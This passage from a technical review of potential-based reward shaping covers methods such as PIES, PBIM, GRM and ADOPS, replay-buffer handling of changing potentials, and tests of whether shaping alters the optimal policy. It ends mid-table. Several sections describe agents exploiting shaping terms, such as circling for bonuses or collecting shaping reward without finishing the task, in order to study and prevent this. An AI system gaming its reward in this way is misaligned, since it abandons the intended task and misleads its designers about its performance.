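The correction also removed the benefit of helpful advice. On the same small grid, the corrected agent with helpful advice learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that, for a positive bonus, Φ becomes more negative during training while the critic's estimates still reflect older potentials closer to 0. Adding back the latest potential therefore subtracts too much from the estimated values of the recommended actions.

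### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns one set of values from R and another from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q_R(s,a) + ξQ_b(s,a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. After that the advice has no effect, so the agent is again learning the original task.

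In tests with Sarsa, PIES reached the optimal policy on the small grid despite harmful advice. With helpful advice, it sped up learning on the small grid, on the 20 by 20 grid and in pole balancing. But the fading speed, set by C, was chosen separately for each case. On the small grid, the best C was 5 for harmful advice and 50 for helpful advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way without extra training runs.

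PIES also doesn't stop the bonus from changing the optimal policy until the weight ξ has fallen far enough. In the two-state task with a bonus of 3, circling remains the best policy for the weighted sum until ξ drops below about 0.70. An agent that has only circled until then has little experience of the exit, so it may need to explore more even though exiting is now optimal.

For DDPG, TD3 and SAC, the natural version uses the separate critics described earlier and weights the bonus by ξ in the actor's loss.

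### Repaying an exploration bonus

Many agents receive a bonus for exploring, called intrinsic motivation. A simple version gives a larger bonus for states the agent has rarely visited. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to predict the outputs of another with fixed random weights, and uses the prediction error as the bonus. This error is larger in unfamiliar states.

Such bonuses depend on the agent's history, so they don't fit an ordinary state potential, and they can distract the agent from its task. In one well-known example, an agent keeps watching a screen of random images because it can never learn to predict them.

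Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives the bonus as usual, and on the last step of the episode the program subtracts everything it has paid, adjusted for discounting. If the episode has N steps, the last shaping term is

−[b₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + b₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + b_{N−2}/γ]

The discounted bonuses then sum to 0 over the whole episode. At any later step, the remaining shaping terms sum to minus the bonuses already received, so the agent's next action can't change that sum. This holds only if a bonus doesn't depend on later actions. Visit counts and RND meet this condition, but empowerment, which rewards states from which the agent could influence many outcomes, generally doesn't.

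The amount owed works like a debt with interest. After each step it becomes

new debt = (old debt + bonus)/γ

In the two-state task with a bonus of 3, an agent that goes from A to B receives a penalty of 3/0.9, or about 3.3, when it exits. If it makes one lap first, the penalty is about 7.4.

If the state includes the debt, PBIM is ordinary potential-based shaping with the debt as the potential. The shaping term γ × new debt − old debt equals the bonus. At termination the potential drops to 0, which subtracts the remaining debt from the reward. But this potential has no upper limit, and an agent that circles forever keeps collecting bonuses that are never subtracted, so the guarantee holds only if episodes end.

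### When the critic doesn't know the debt

DDPG, TD3 and SAC usually train the critic on single steps, which can break the guarantee if the state leaves out the debt. Suppose the agent in the two-state task has always gone from A to B and exited, with a bonus of 3 for arriving at B. The critic learns that exiting is worth 10 − 3.3 = 6.7. It estimates the value of returning as

0.9 × (3 + 0.9 × 6.7) ≈ 8.1

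This looks better than exiting because the estimate includes the second bonus but not the second repayment. The correct value is 4.8. Adding the debt to the state fixes the problem in principle. At a time-out, the program must also treat the debt like any other potential, which means not subtracting it if the critic still counts future value.

Forbes and colleagues noticed that, because exploration bonuses are usually positive, the correction at the last step is a large penalty, and the agent may learn to avoid ending the task. Their normalized version subtracts the running average bonus from each bonus, so the final correction averages about 0.

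They tested both versions with PPO in a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The network had memory, which can help when rewards depend on history. The bonus was a weight divided by the number of visits to a state in the current episode. Each table cell shows the training steps needed to reach a reliable policy and the average episode length afterwards.

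| Bonus weight, discount | Normalized PBIM | Plain bonus | PBIM without normalization | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.99 | 1.67 million, 36.4 | 1.46 million, 37.3 | 2.29 million, 37.1 | 2.95 million, 35.9 |
| 0.02, 0.995 | 1.67 million, 51.8 | 2.88 million, 60.5 | not solved | not solved |
| 0.025, 0.995 | 1.26 million, 51.2 | 6.07 million, 62.0 | not solved | not solved |

Normalized PBIM helped more as the bonus grew, but the plain version learned slightly faster with the smallest bonus. Forbes and colleagues report the spread across 16 parallel processes, which is weak evidence of how much separate training runs would differ.

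Forbes and colleagues also trained tabular Q-learning with RND to walk along a cliff to a goal. Both the plain bonus and PBIM without normalization kept the agent from reaching the goal. With normalized PBIM, the agent did as well as one without any bonus. They attribute the unnormalized version's failure to the bias against episode endings. Q-learning also trains on single steps, so the missing debt may have contributed. On a longer cliff, none of the agents learned a stable policy, though the one with normalized PBIM earned more than the one without a bonus.

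### Repaying sooner

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalized the idea as generalized reward matching (GRM). A matching function m(t,i) sets what share of the bonus from step i the agent repays at step t. The shaping term is

Fₜ = bₜ − Σ m(t,i) bᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the agent can't repay a bonus before receiving it. PBIM is the special case in which the whole repayment comes at the end.

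A simple method is to subtract each bonus, scaled up to offset discounting, after D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. In the two-state task with D = 1 and a bonus of 3, the agent receives 3 for arriving at B and loses about 3.3 on its next move, whether it exits or returns. An ordinary potential of 3.3 at B gives the same rewards. With D = 1, the critic needs only the previous bonus as extra input, rather than the total of all bonuses still to be subtracted.

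In the same kinds of small environment, some GRM versions learned better than both PBIM and the plain bonus.

The delay matters much more in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 4,500 steps, the amount subtracted at the end to cancel the first bonus is about 10¹⁹ times that bonus. The agent quickly learned to stand still and never scored. Shorter delays worked better, and a delay of one step worked best.

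### Correcting only the harmful part

Canceling the bonus later makes its total independent of the agent's actions, which is more than invariance requires. In the two-state task, a bonus of 1 is harmless, but PBIM and GRM still cancel it. They would also cancel a second copy of the task reward.

Forbes and colleagues' 2025 method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would reverse a preference. It needs separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, V_R and V_b. For each transition, the program calculates

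x = V_R(s) − Q_R(s,a) + V_b(s) − γV_b(s′) − b

This is the change in the bonus that would make the action's total value equal to the current policy's. The program then adds:

- **min(0, x − ε)** if Q_R(s,a) is below V_R(s), where ε is a tiny positive number. This keeps an action that is worse for the task below the policy's total value.
- **max(0, x)** otherwise. This keeps an action that is at least as good for the task from falling below that value.

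Suppose the agent in the two-state task currently exits and the bonus for arriving at B is 3. Returning is then worth 10.8 in total, so the program subtracts slightly more than 0.8 to bring it just below 10. With a bonus of 1, returning is worth 9 and the program changes nothing.

ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. But the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a further condition on the training algorithm. If the agent already circles with a bonus of 3, circling is worth 14.2. ADOPS raises the value of exiting to 14.2, so the two actions tie. Exiting becomes better as soon as the agent exits some of the time. Forbes and colleagues assume that training won't settle on a policy like this, where a small change in behavior would reveal a better option. An agent that explores too little might still keep circling.

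Value estimates are poor early in training, so the experiments also included a variant called ADOPES, which starts with the plain bonus and phases in the full correction.

They compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, using PPO with RND:

| Method | Runs | Final task return compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 per version | zero |
| GRM with D = 1 | 10 per version | significantly lower |
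| PIES | 20 | lower, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, but the paper reports no significant difference |
| ADOPES | 20 | significantly higher (p = 0.038) |

PIES did well at first, then declined as the bonus's weight approached 0 halfway through training, and never recovered. The agent apparently still needed the bonus to find rewards. GRM keeps its bonus throughout, but once the critic is accurate, a trip to an unexplored room earns no more bonus in total than staying put. ADOPS can keep such a trip attractive unless it conflicts with the task values learned so far. This explanation fits the results, but they come from a single game, and only ADOPES has a clear advantage over plain RND.

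### What DDPG, TD3 and SAC would need

Wu and colleagues' experiments used TD3, but the tests of conversion, PIES, PBIM, GRM and ADOPS used Sarsa, tabular Q-learning or PPO, all on tasks with a short list of possible actions. Those tests don't show how well the methods work with continuous actions, a replay buffer and a critic trained on single steps.

The main open question for PBIM and GRM is whether a critic can learn from a state that includes past bonuses. The amount PBIM must later subtract to cancel its bonuses can span many orders of magnitude in a long episode, so subtracting each bonus after a short delay is the more plausible choice.

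ADOPS raises two further problems. Its correction depends on the current value estimates, so a correction stored in the replay buffer goes out of date and has to be recalculated for each batch. The second problem arises in DDPG and TD3, where V_R(s) is Q_R at the actor's chosen action. The rule therefore switches between its two cases at the same action where the actor update uses the critic's gradient, and a small error in the critic can decide which case applies.

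## What happens when the potential changes during training?

Changing the potential during training preserves the optimal policies if each state's potential has the same value when the agent arrives as when it leaves on the next step. This guarantee is harder to rely on in DDPG, TD3 and SAC because their replay buffers mix transitions from many versions of the potential.

### How the terms still cancel

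Earlier proofs of policy invariance assumed that a state's potential never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this assumption. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

where Φ_k is the potential in use at step k. Over three steps, the discounted terms add up to

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] = γ³Φ₃(s₃) − Φ₀(s₀)

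The agent gains Φ₁(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves, so the two cancel, as they do with a fixed potential.

The shaping rewards no longer cancel if a state's potential changes between the agent's arrival and departure. In the two-state task, suppose the potential at B rises from 5 to 8 while the agent is there. The agent receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for arriving and loses 8 for leaving, so the visit's discounted total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 8 = −2.7 instead of 0. A program can avoid this by storing the potential calculated on each arrival and reusing it when the agent leaves.

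When a designer fades a potential out with a weight w, the correct shaping term is γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s), as Bahrpeyma points out. Multiplying the whole shaping term by w_k instead leaves a remainder of (w_{k−1} − w_k)Φ(s_k) at each later step. If the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a million steps, the remainder is only a millionth of the potential per step, but if the weight drops to 0 all at once, the agent keeps the full potential of the state it is in.

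Bahrpeyma sets out the conditions for the result:

- Shaping changes neither the task reward nor how the environment responds to actions.
- In an endless task, the potentials stay within fixed limits across all states and versions. In a task that ends, the terminal potential is 0.
- The program knows each potential when it needs it and doesn't revise it afterwards.

For a fixed starting state, all policies then keep their ranking, even if the potential never converges. But according to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko mainly studied randomly generated potentials and did not show that these improved learning.

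A changing potential also creates a problem for the critic, because shaping now lowers the Q-values in state s by Φ_k(s), which depends on when the agent visits s. An ordinary critic takes only s and a as input, so it learns a blend of the Q-values from different times. If the potential follows a fixed schedule, adding the time to the critic's input solves this. If it depends on a network's weights or the replay buffer's contents, the input would have to include those too. Bahrpeyma therefore warns that invariance in the problem with these added inputs doesn't establish invariance in the original task.

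### Three ways to treat old transitions

When the potential changes, a program with a replay buffer can keep the stored shaping rewards, recompute them using the new potential for both the starting and arrival states, or update only the arrival state's term. Suppose the potential was 2 at both A and B when the agent collected its data, and later rises to 4 at both. The table shows the resulting shaping terms and the values of two choices at B.

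| Treatment | F for moving between A and B | F for exiting | Exit at once | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stored reward | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Recompute both terms | 3.6 − 4 = −0.4 | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| Recompute the arrival term only | 3.6 − 2 = +1.6 | −2 | 8 | 16 |

With the first two treatments, exiting is better than circling by 10, as it is without shaping. The third treatment turns a shaping term of −0.2 into a bonus of 1.6 that no trajectory earned, which makes circling optimal. A program could make this mistake by saving Φ(s) with each transition but computing Φ(s′) with the latest network.

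Keeping the stored rewards is harmless in the table because every transition comes from the same version of the potential, but a real buffer contains several versions. Suppose the potential at B rises from 0 to 5 while A stays at 0. If all the stored moves from B back to A are old and all other transitions are new, the critic learns a value of 8.1 for returning to A and 5 for exiting. Returning can also look better when only some of those moves are old. If exits and moves from A to B contain the same share of old transitions, this happens once the share among moves back to A is about 38 percentage points higher.

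An improving agent can easily create this imbalance, since it stops taking actions it has learned to avoid. The error partly corrects itself, because an agent that resumes returning to A collects new transitions with the correct penalty of 5. But its policy may fluctuate until the old transitions leave the buffer.

Recomputing both terms puts the whole buffer under the new potential, but the critic's estimates still reflect the old one. In the example with potentials of 2, an accurate critic gives A a shaped value of 9 − 2 = 7. When the potentials rise to 4, the new target is 10 − 4 = 6 for exiting and −0.4 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.9 for returning. The gap between the two actions shrinks from 1.9 to 0.1 and recovers only as the critic learns the lower shaped value of A. If the potentials had risen to 5, returning would have temporarily had the higher target.

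Raising the potential by 2 has the same effect as adding 2 to the critic's estimates of task value, as in Wiewiora's result on initial Q-values. An improved potential therefore gives the agent new guidance mid-training, but any change can also disturb values the critic has already learned correctly.

Bahrpeyma separates three properties that discussions of this problem often confuse:

- **Correct pairing** means that the arrival and departure terms cancel along the agent's actual path.
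- **Faithful storage** means that the program can reproduce the reward the agent received at the time.
- **A stationary target** means that the critic's training target doesn't move because of changes in the potential.

Storing both potentials with each transition ensures the first two but not the third. Recomputing both terms gives a valid fixed-potential reward at any moment, but the original reward is lost and the target changes with every update. Recomputing only the arrival term breaks the pairing.

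Bahrpeyma also suggests either freezing the potential for long periods and clearing or reweighting the replay buffer between them, or limiting how fast the potential can change. Clearing the buffer gives up much of the data reuse that makes off-policy methods attractive. Methods that sum rewards over several steps need extra care, because mixing versions of the potential within one sum can stop the shaping terms from cancelling.

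Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that isolates these trade-offs. In the two-state calculations, recomputing both terms works better when updates are small or rare, because the critic can recover between them. A stored mixture lasts until the old transitions leave the buffer, which can take a million steps with a common buffer size.

### A potential taken from the critic

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential, Φ(s) = ηV(s), where the number η sets its strength. In DQN, V(s) is the highest Q-value in the state. In TD3, it is the critic's estimate for the actor's action. The program changes the reward just before calculating the critic's target, so old potentials don't build up in the buffer. On a step that doesn't end the task, the target becomes

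R + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s)

The critic's estimate now appears in its own reward. For a table of Q-values that each update replaces completely, the paper proves that the estimates converge if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). They settle at

Q₀(s,a) − η/(1 + η) × V₀(s)

where Q₀ and V₀ are the optimal values without shaping. As with a fixed potential, this leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

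The proven upper limit on η is about 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and 0.005 when γ = 0.99. Above this limit, the value estimates can keep swinging by larger and larger amounts, as they do in the two-state task when η = 1 and every estimate starts at 0. The first update raises the value of exiting to 10, so the potential at B also becomes 10. The second update sets the value of exiting to 10 − 10 = 0 and raises the value of A to 18. After the third update, the estimated value of returning to A is 32.4.

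Smaller updates can prevent this. If each update moves the estimate for exiting only slightly, the potential moves with it, and the estimate settles at 5, where it equals 10 minus itself. This helps explain why the method worked in deep networks with values of η far above the limit.

The main experiments used DQN on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting. The best overall η was about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit for γ = 0.99. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubling in five of them, and got worse in six others.

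The comparison favors the shaped agents because they could use the best of six settings for each game, while the baseline had only one. Some of the improvement may also come from faster updates. The paper proves that, for a simple method that learns state values, this shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same number. The equivalence is not exact for DQN, but testing an unshaped DQN with a higher learning rate would have helped show whether faster updates explain part of the improvement.

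The evidence for TD3 is weaker. On Pendulum, a simple balancing task, the method improved learning over a wide range of η, with 20 runs per setting. The gain on Hopper was so small that it could be noise, and the method did not significantly improve learning on Humanoid.

In the experiments, taking the potential from the current critic also worked far better than taking it from the slowly changing target network, although Bahrpeyma suggests the target network as a safeguard. This may be because DQN freezes the target network for 1,000 steps at a time. The critic then has time to fit each target closely, so the estimate for exiting could swing between 10 and 0 as in the example. DDPG, TD3 and SAC usually update their target networks gradually, which should dampen such swings.

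The feedback loop also amplifies some of the critic's errors. With η = 2 and γ = 0.99, overestimating the next state's value by 1 raises the target by 2.97 instead of 0.99, and overestimating the current state's value by 1 lowers it by 2. An error shared by both states therefore has about the same effect as it would without the loop, but an error in only one state has a larger effect. Bahrpeyma found no general conditions under which such a loop is stable with neural networks and replay.

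### A potential learned from images

Müller and Kudenko trained SAC with their potential, which is learned from a vision language model's comparisons of camera images. Every 4,000 steps, the vision language model compared 20 more pairs of images from the agent's experience. Their program then trained the potential network on the results and recomputed the shaping rewards in the buffer.

The buffer holds 200,000 transitions, so recomputing its potentials every 4,000 steps takes up to 200,000 image evaluations each time, or about 50 per step. Calculating the potentials for every training batch of 512 transitions would take about 1,000 evaluations per update. If the agent makes one update per step, recomputing the whole buffer takes fewer evaluations.

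Müller and Kudenko tested the method on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, and three in a simulated kitchen. The agent received a reward of 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position, and 0 otherwise. They ran each method five times on each task. To check the model's answers, they compared them with labels based on the object's distance from its goal and the gripper's distance from the object. Always choosing the same image would score 49.5%.

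| Task | Label accuracy | Compared with SAC on the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | faster |
| Turn a burner knob | 70.2% | faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | faster, and faster than a hand-designed dense reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | slightly better |

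Label accuracy alone doesn't predict how well an agent will learn. Labels were most accurate for the microwave and burner tasks, but agents learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen than in Meta-World, probably because the kitchen tasks are harder to explore.

Müller and Kudenko's comparison with RL-VLM-F provides more direct evidence for the potential-based form. RL-VLM-F, the method they built on, uses the network's score directly as a reward. They added this reward to the sparse one and trained SAC on the sum. It helped about as much as the potential on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. They attribute the interference to labeling errors that rewarded the wrong behavior. The results don't show whether the optimal policy changed or the agents failed to find it.

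In another test on the door task, they replaced the vision language model with correct labels and flipped a set share of them, with 20 runs per setting. Learning generally got faster as accuracy rose, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upward. When every label was wrong, the agents started more slowly than unshaped SAC but eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may make exploration more efficient. The shaped agents' replay buffer was also a fifth the size of the unshaped agents', which may have contributed to the difference.

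Müller and Kudenko cite Devlin and Kudenko's result to argue that the optimal policies stay the same while the potential changes. Bahrpeyma questions whether the result applies and does not count the guarantee as verified. If the program recomputed only the next state's potential in each shaping reward, the potentials would not cancel. If it recomputed the potentials of both the current and next states, the reward would have the ordinary fixed-potential form at each moment, but SAC would be training on a new shaped task after every update. Neither case matches the step-by-step process in Devlin and Kudenko's theorem.

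The second reading seems more likely, because Müller and Kudenko define the shaping term with a single potential and say they recompute the shaping rewards with the updated network. Under this reading, each shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original. It is still unproven that SAC converges while the tasks keep changing, and Müller and Kudenko say that frequent changes may hinder convergence.

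The limit of 0.9 on the potential probably helps. With γ = 0.99, holding the object at its goal yields a discounted return of up to about 100, so the largest possible change in the potential is less than 1% of that. But before the agent has found the goal, the shaping term is its only source of reward, so changes in the potential matter much more.

### Other learned shaping terms

Some methods use potentials but do not pair them correctly. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on each. They trained their agent with PPO, but the same shaping term could go into SAC or TD3. For a subgoal g, it is

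γΦ(s′,g) − Φ(s,g)

When the agent completes subgoal g, the next step uses a new subgoal, g′. The agent has gained γΦ(s′,g) but loses only Φ(s′,g′). If the potential is 1 for the completed subgoal and 0 for the new one, the agent keeps γ, so the shaping term becomes an ad hoc milestone bonus.

Hounwanou and colleagues claim that the optimal policies stay the same no matter how wrong the scores are. Their numerical check used a three-state task with one fixed potential per state, so it could not detect a problem caused by changing subgoals. Using γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g) instead would make the potentials cancel again, as long as the agent's state includes the current subgoal.

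Many other methods do not use potentials. Bahrpeyma describes one from 2025 that bases its bonus on estimated success rates in different parts of the state space. In another, a teacher program adjusts the weights of extra rewards for simulated navigation and off-road driving. A 2024 method trains a second agent to supply rewards for continuous-control tasks. None of these three methods has a proof of invariance. A 2026 method builds a "potential landscape" from a learned model of the environment, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm that its reward has the potential-based form.

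The teacher program and the reward agent both adjust the shaping term according to how well the learner performs the task. This can reveal that a term is harmful, which a proof of invariance cannot. A designer could in principle combine the two approaches by adjusting a potential according to task return and pairing its values correctly, but Bahrpeyma found no method that does both.

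## How can one check whether a shaping term has changed the task?

A designer can prove that a shaping term F is potential-based, and so can't change the optimal policy, by reading the code or adding up F by hand. Training runs take far more computation and are less conclusive, because a poor result can have several causes.

### Reading the code

The designer first has to separate the shaping term from the task reward, which can be hard if the program uses one combined formula. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose that the task reward should measure outcomes, while shaping rewards a particular way of achieving them. For a self-driving car, avoiding collisions is an outcome, but staying near the centre of the lane is a way of driving. They reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents and confidently identified shaping in 13. They examined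 eight of those in detail, and none separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed policy invariance.

Four questions then decide whether F is potential-based:

1. Does the code calculate γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the same version of Φ in both places?
2. Does Φ depend only on the state?
3. Is γ the same number that the critic's target uses?
4. Does the code replace Φ(s′) with 0 at termination but not at truncation?

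If every answer is yes and Φ is bounded, the theorem applies. If any answer is no, its guarantee is lost. Bahrpeyma contrasts shaping terms with rewards learned from human preferences, which can't be checked this way because there is no known task reward to compare them with.

### Adding up F around a loop

If the formula is hard to read, the designer can test the numbers it produces. For a potential-based term, the discounted sum of F over n steps that start and end in the same state s is

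γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) = (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

Dividing the sum by γⁿ − 1 therefore gives the potential of s, and every loop through s must give the same value. The table shows this calculation for the loop from B to A and back in the two-state task.

| | Bonus of 1 for moving from A to B | Potential of 5 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of F | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = −0.95 |
| Implied Φ(B) | 0.9/(−0.19) ≈ −4.74 | −0.95/(−0.19) = 5 |
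| F for exiting, if potential-based | 4.74 | −5 |
| Actual F for exiting | 0 | −5 |

Detecting the bonus requires checking the exit as well as the loop, because potentials of about −4.74 at B and −5.26 at A would give the same rewards for moving between the two states. With those potentials, exiting from B should earn 4.74, since the terminal potential must be 0.

A different loop would also show that the bonus doesn't come from a potential. If the agent could wait at B for a step, its bonus for waiting would be 0. This implies a potential of 0 at B, which contradicts the −4.74 from the other loop. With the real potential, the shaping reward for waiting is 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and dividing by 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 gives 5 again. Going round the original loop twice adds no information, because it always gives the same answer as going round once.

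Jenner and colleagues proved a general version of this test. A bounded F is potential-based exactly when all endless paths from the same state have the same discounted sum of F. An episode that terminates counts as an endless path with no reward after the end. A designer who knows Φ can use recorded episodes to check the code quickly. The discounted sum of F must be −Φ(s₀) if the episode terminated, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) if a time limit stopped it after n steps. Any difference larger than rounding error means there is a bug.

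They also describe a shorter test, which compares two-step routes with the same start and end. If such routes always have equal sums, F is potential-based, provided that any two moves from a state can lead to a common state one step later. A grid in which the agent can undo every move meets this condition. The two-state task doesn't, because the agent can't reach the same state in one step from both A and G. Every shaping term, including the bonus, therefore passes the short test there.

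The guarantee doesn't cover a shaping term that fails any of these tests, but the term may still leave the optimal policy unchanged, as the bonus of 1 does. Checking loops is also hard in continuous control, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that doesn't need loops. It first converts each reward into a standard form that removes any potential:

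C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R changes the average by exactly the opposite amount, so C stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 if the rewards differ only by a potential and a positive scale factor, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

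The next table compares R with R + F in the two-state task, giving equal weight to all nine pairs of states.

| Shaping term | EPIC distance | Optimal choice at B under R + F |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of 5 at B | 0 | exit |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.05 | exit |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.10 | exit |
| Bonus of 2.2 | 0.11 | circle |
| Bonus of 3 | 0.14 | circle |

The distance grows smoothly with the bonus and does not show where the optimal policy changes. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on the lost task return. The limit falls to 0 as the distance does, but it can be very loose. For the bonus of 1, it is more than 200 in a task where no policy can lose more than 10. Their theory also assumes that the task never ends, so EPIC can miss a wrong terminal potential unless the comparison includes the zero rewards after the end.

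In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, EPIC correctly gave a distance below 0.001 for a sparse reward and its shaped version. Correlating episode returns gave 0.56 for the same pair. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from each return, so random starting positions made equivalent rewards look different.

The EPIC distance also depends on the transitions used to compute it. For a maze task, Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except at a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance was only 0.017 on transitions from random movement and almost 0 on transitions from an expert, yet agents trained on this reward performed very badly. Mixing random and expert movement raised the distance to 0.397. A designer using EPIC to look for loopholes therefore needs transitions from the places where an agent might exploit them.

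EPIC also evaluates rewards on random pairs of states, many of which are impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) showed that EPIC can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. The paper's alternative distance accounts for the environment's real transitions. In small random environments, it correlated with the actual loss in return at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. It was less precise on a simulated two-joint arm, where the estimated distance between a reward and its potential-shaped copy was about 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate for a reward with the opposite sign was 1.71, so the estimates were still useful for ranking rewards.

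### Comparing trajectories

People often find it easier to rank two outcomes than to judge a formula. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions for which the researchers could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return.

They then asked how often a driver must succeed before driving becomes better than staying parked. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −5. Driving breaks even at a success probability p where

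10p − 5(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. Now suppose a progress bonus adds 4 to a full trip and 2 to a trip that ends in a crash halfway. The break-even probability falls to 3/17, or about 18%, so the bonus makes the agent accept more crashes. A potential-based term would leave it at one third, because it changes all three discounted returns by the same amount.

Under the strictest of the nine published rewards, an agent could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be rated acceptable. The crash rate for those drivers is Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. These results are for the combined rewards, so they don't show how much of the problem came from shaping.

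To test a shaping term, a designer can calculate the returns of complete trajectories from the same starting state under R and R + F, using the learner's discount factor. If the ranking changes, F isn't potential-based. Even if the ranking stays the same, the agent may still exploit the term through a trajectory that nobody thought to test. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking for unintended incentives by hand is impractical in a task as complex as driving, and calls for automatic tests.

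### Checking during training

Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the task return and the shaped return separately. Of the eight papers with shaping that they examined closely, only three reported any return. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether an agent collides often because of its reward or because it learned poorly.

The designer should judge the trained agent on R alone, but a drop in task return does not prove that the optimum has moved. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, a potential that preserved the optimal policies still stopped some agents from learning. A good result also doesn't prove that the reward matches the task. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent behaves perfectly while it can reach A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the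 user's worst outcome.

A more informative test compares the agent with a reference policy that does better on R, such as a hand-written controller or an agent trained without shaping. The designer measures both policies' discounted returns under R + F from the same starting states:

- **If the shaped agent scores higher on R + F**, the shaping term has reversed the ranking of the two policies. A potential-based term can't do this. If the reference policy is optimal for R, the optimum has moved.
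- **If the reference policy scores higher on R + F**, the agent has missed a policy that its own reward favors. The designer should look at exploration and the critic first.

For SAC, including the entropy bonus in both policies' returns shows which policy scores higher under the full objective. Knox and colleagues similarly suggest changing a single trajectory just enough to remove the bad behavior, then checking which version receives more reward.

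Another test is to remove F late in training. The designer continues training two copies of the agent from the same point, one with F and one without. If only the copy without F improves on R, F was limiting the agent, either by changing the optimum or by making learning harder. With DDPG, TD3 or SAC, the program must also remove F from the rewards in the replay buffer of the copy without F. Removing F can temporarily lower performance even if F comes from a valid potential, because the values the critic should predict rise by Φ(s).

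The copy without F may fail to improve even if the term was harmful. With a bonus of 3 in the two-state task, the agent that always took the action with the highest estimate kept circling and never tried the exit. If the designer removes the bonus, the agent's estimate for returning shrinks towards 0 but stays above its estimate for exiting, which is exactly 0, so the agent keeps circling.

Training agents with different weights on F can show how close an ad hoc term is to replacing the task, as circling does in the two-state task. If the term is potential-based, poor results at large weights suggest a learning problem rather than a changed task. Each weight needs several runs with different random seeds.

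### Diagnosing rewards written by language models

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested an automatic version of these checks. A language model wrote a reward function, and PPO trained on it for 500 episodes. If the mean shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the program sent the language model a warning that the agent might be collecting shaping rewards without doing the task. The language model could revise the reward up to three times.

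In DoorKey, another small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, one generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The table shows average success rates, mostly over ten runs, for DoorKey and a similar task, KeyCorridor.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
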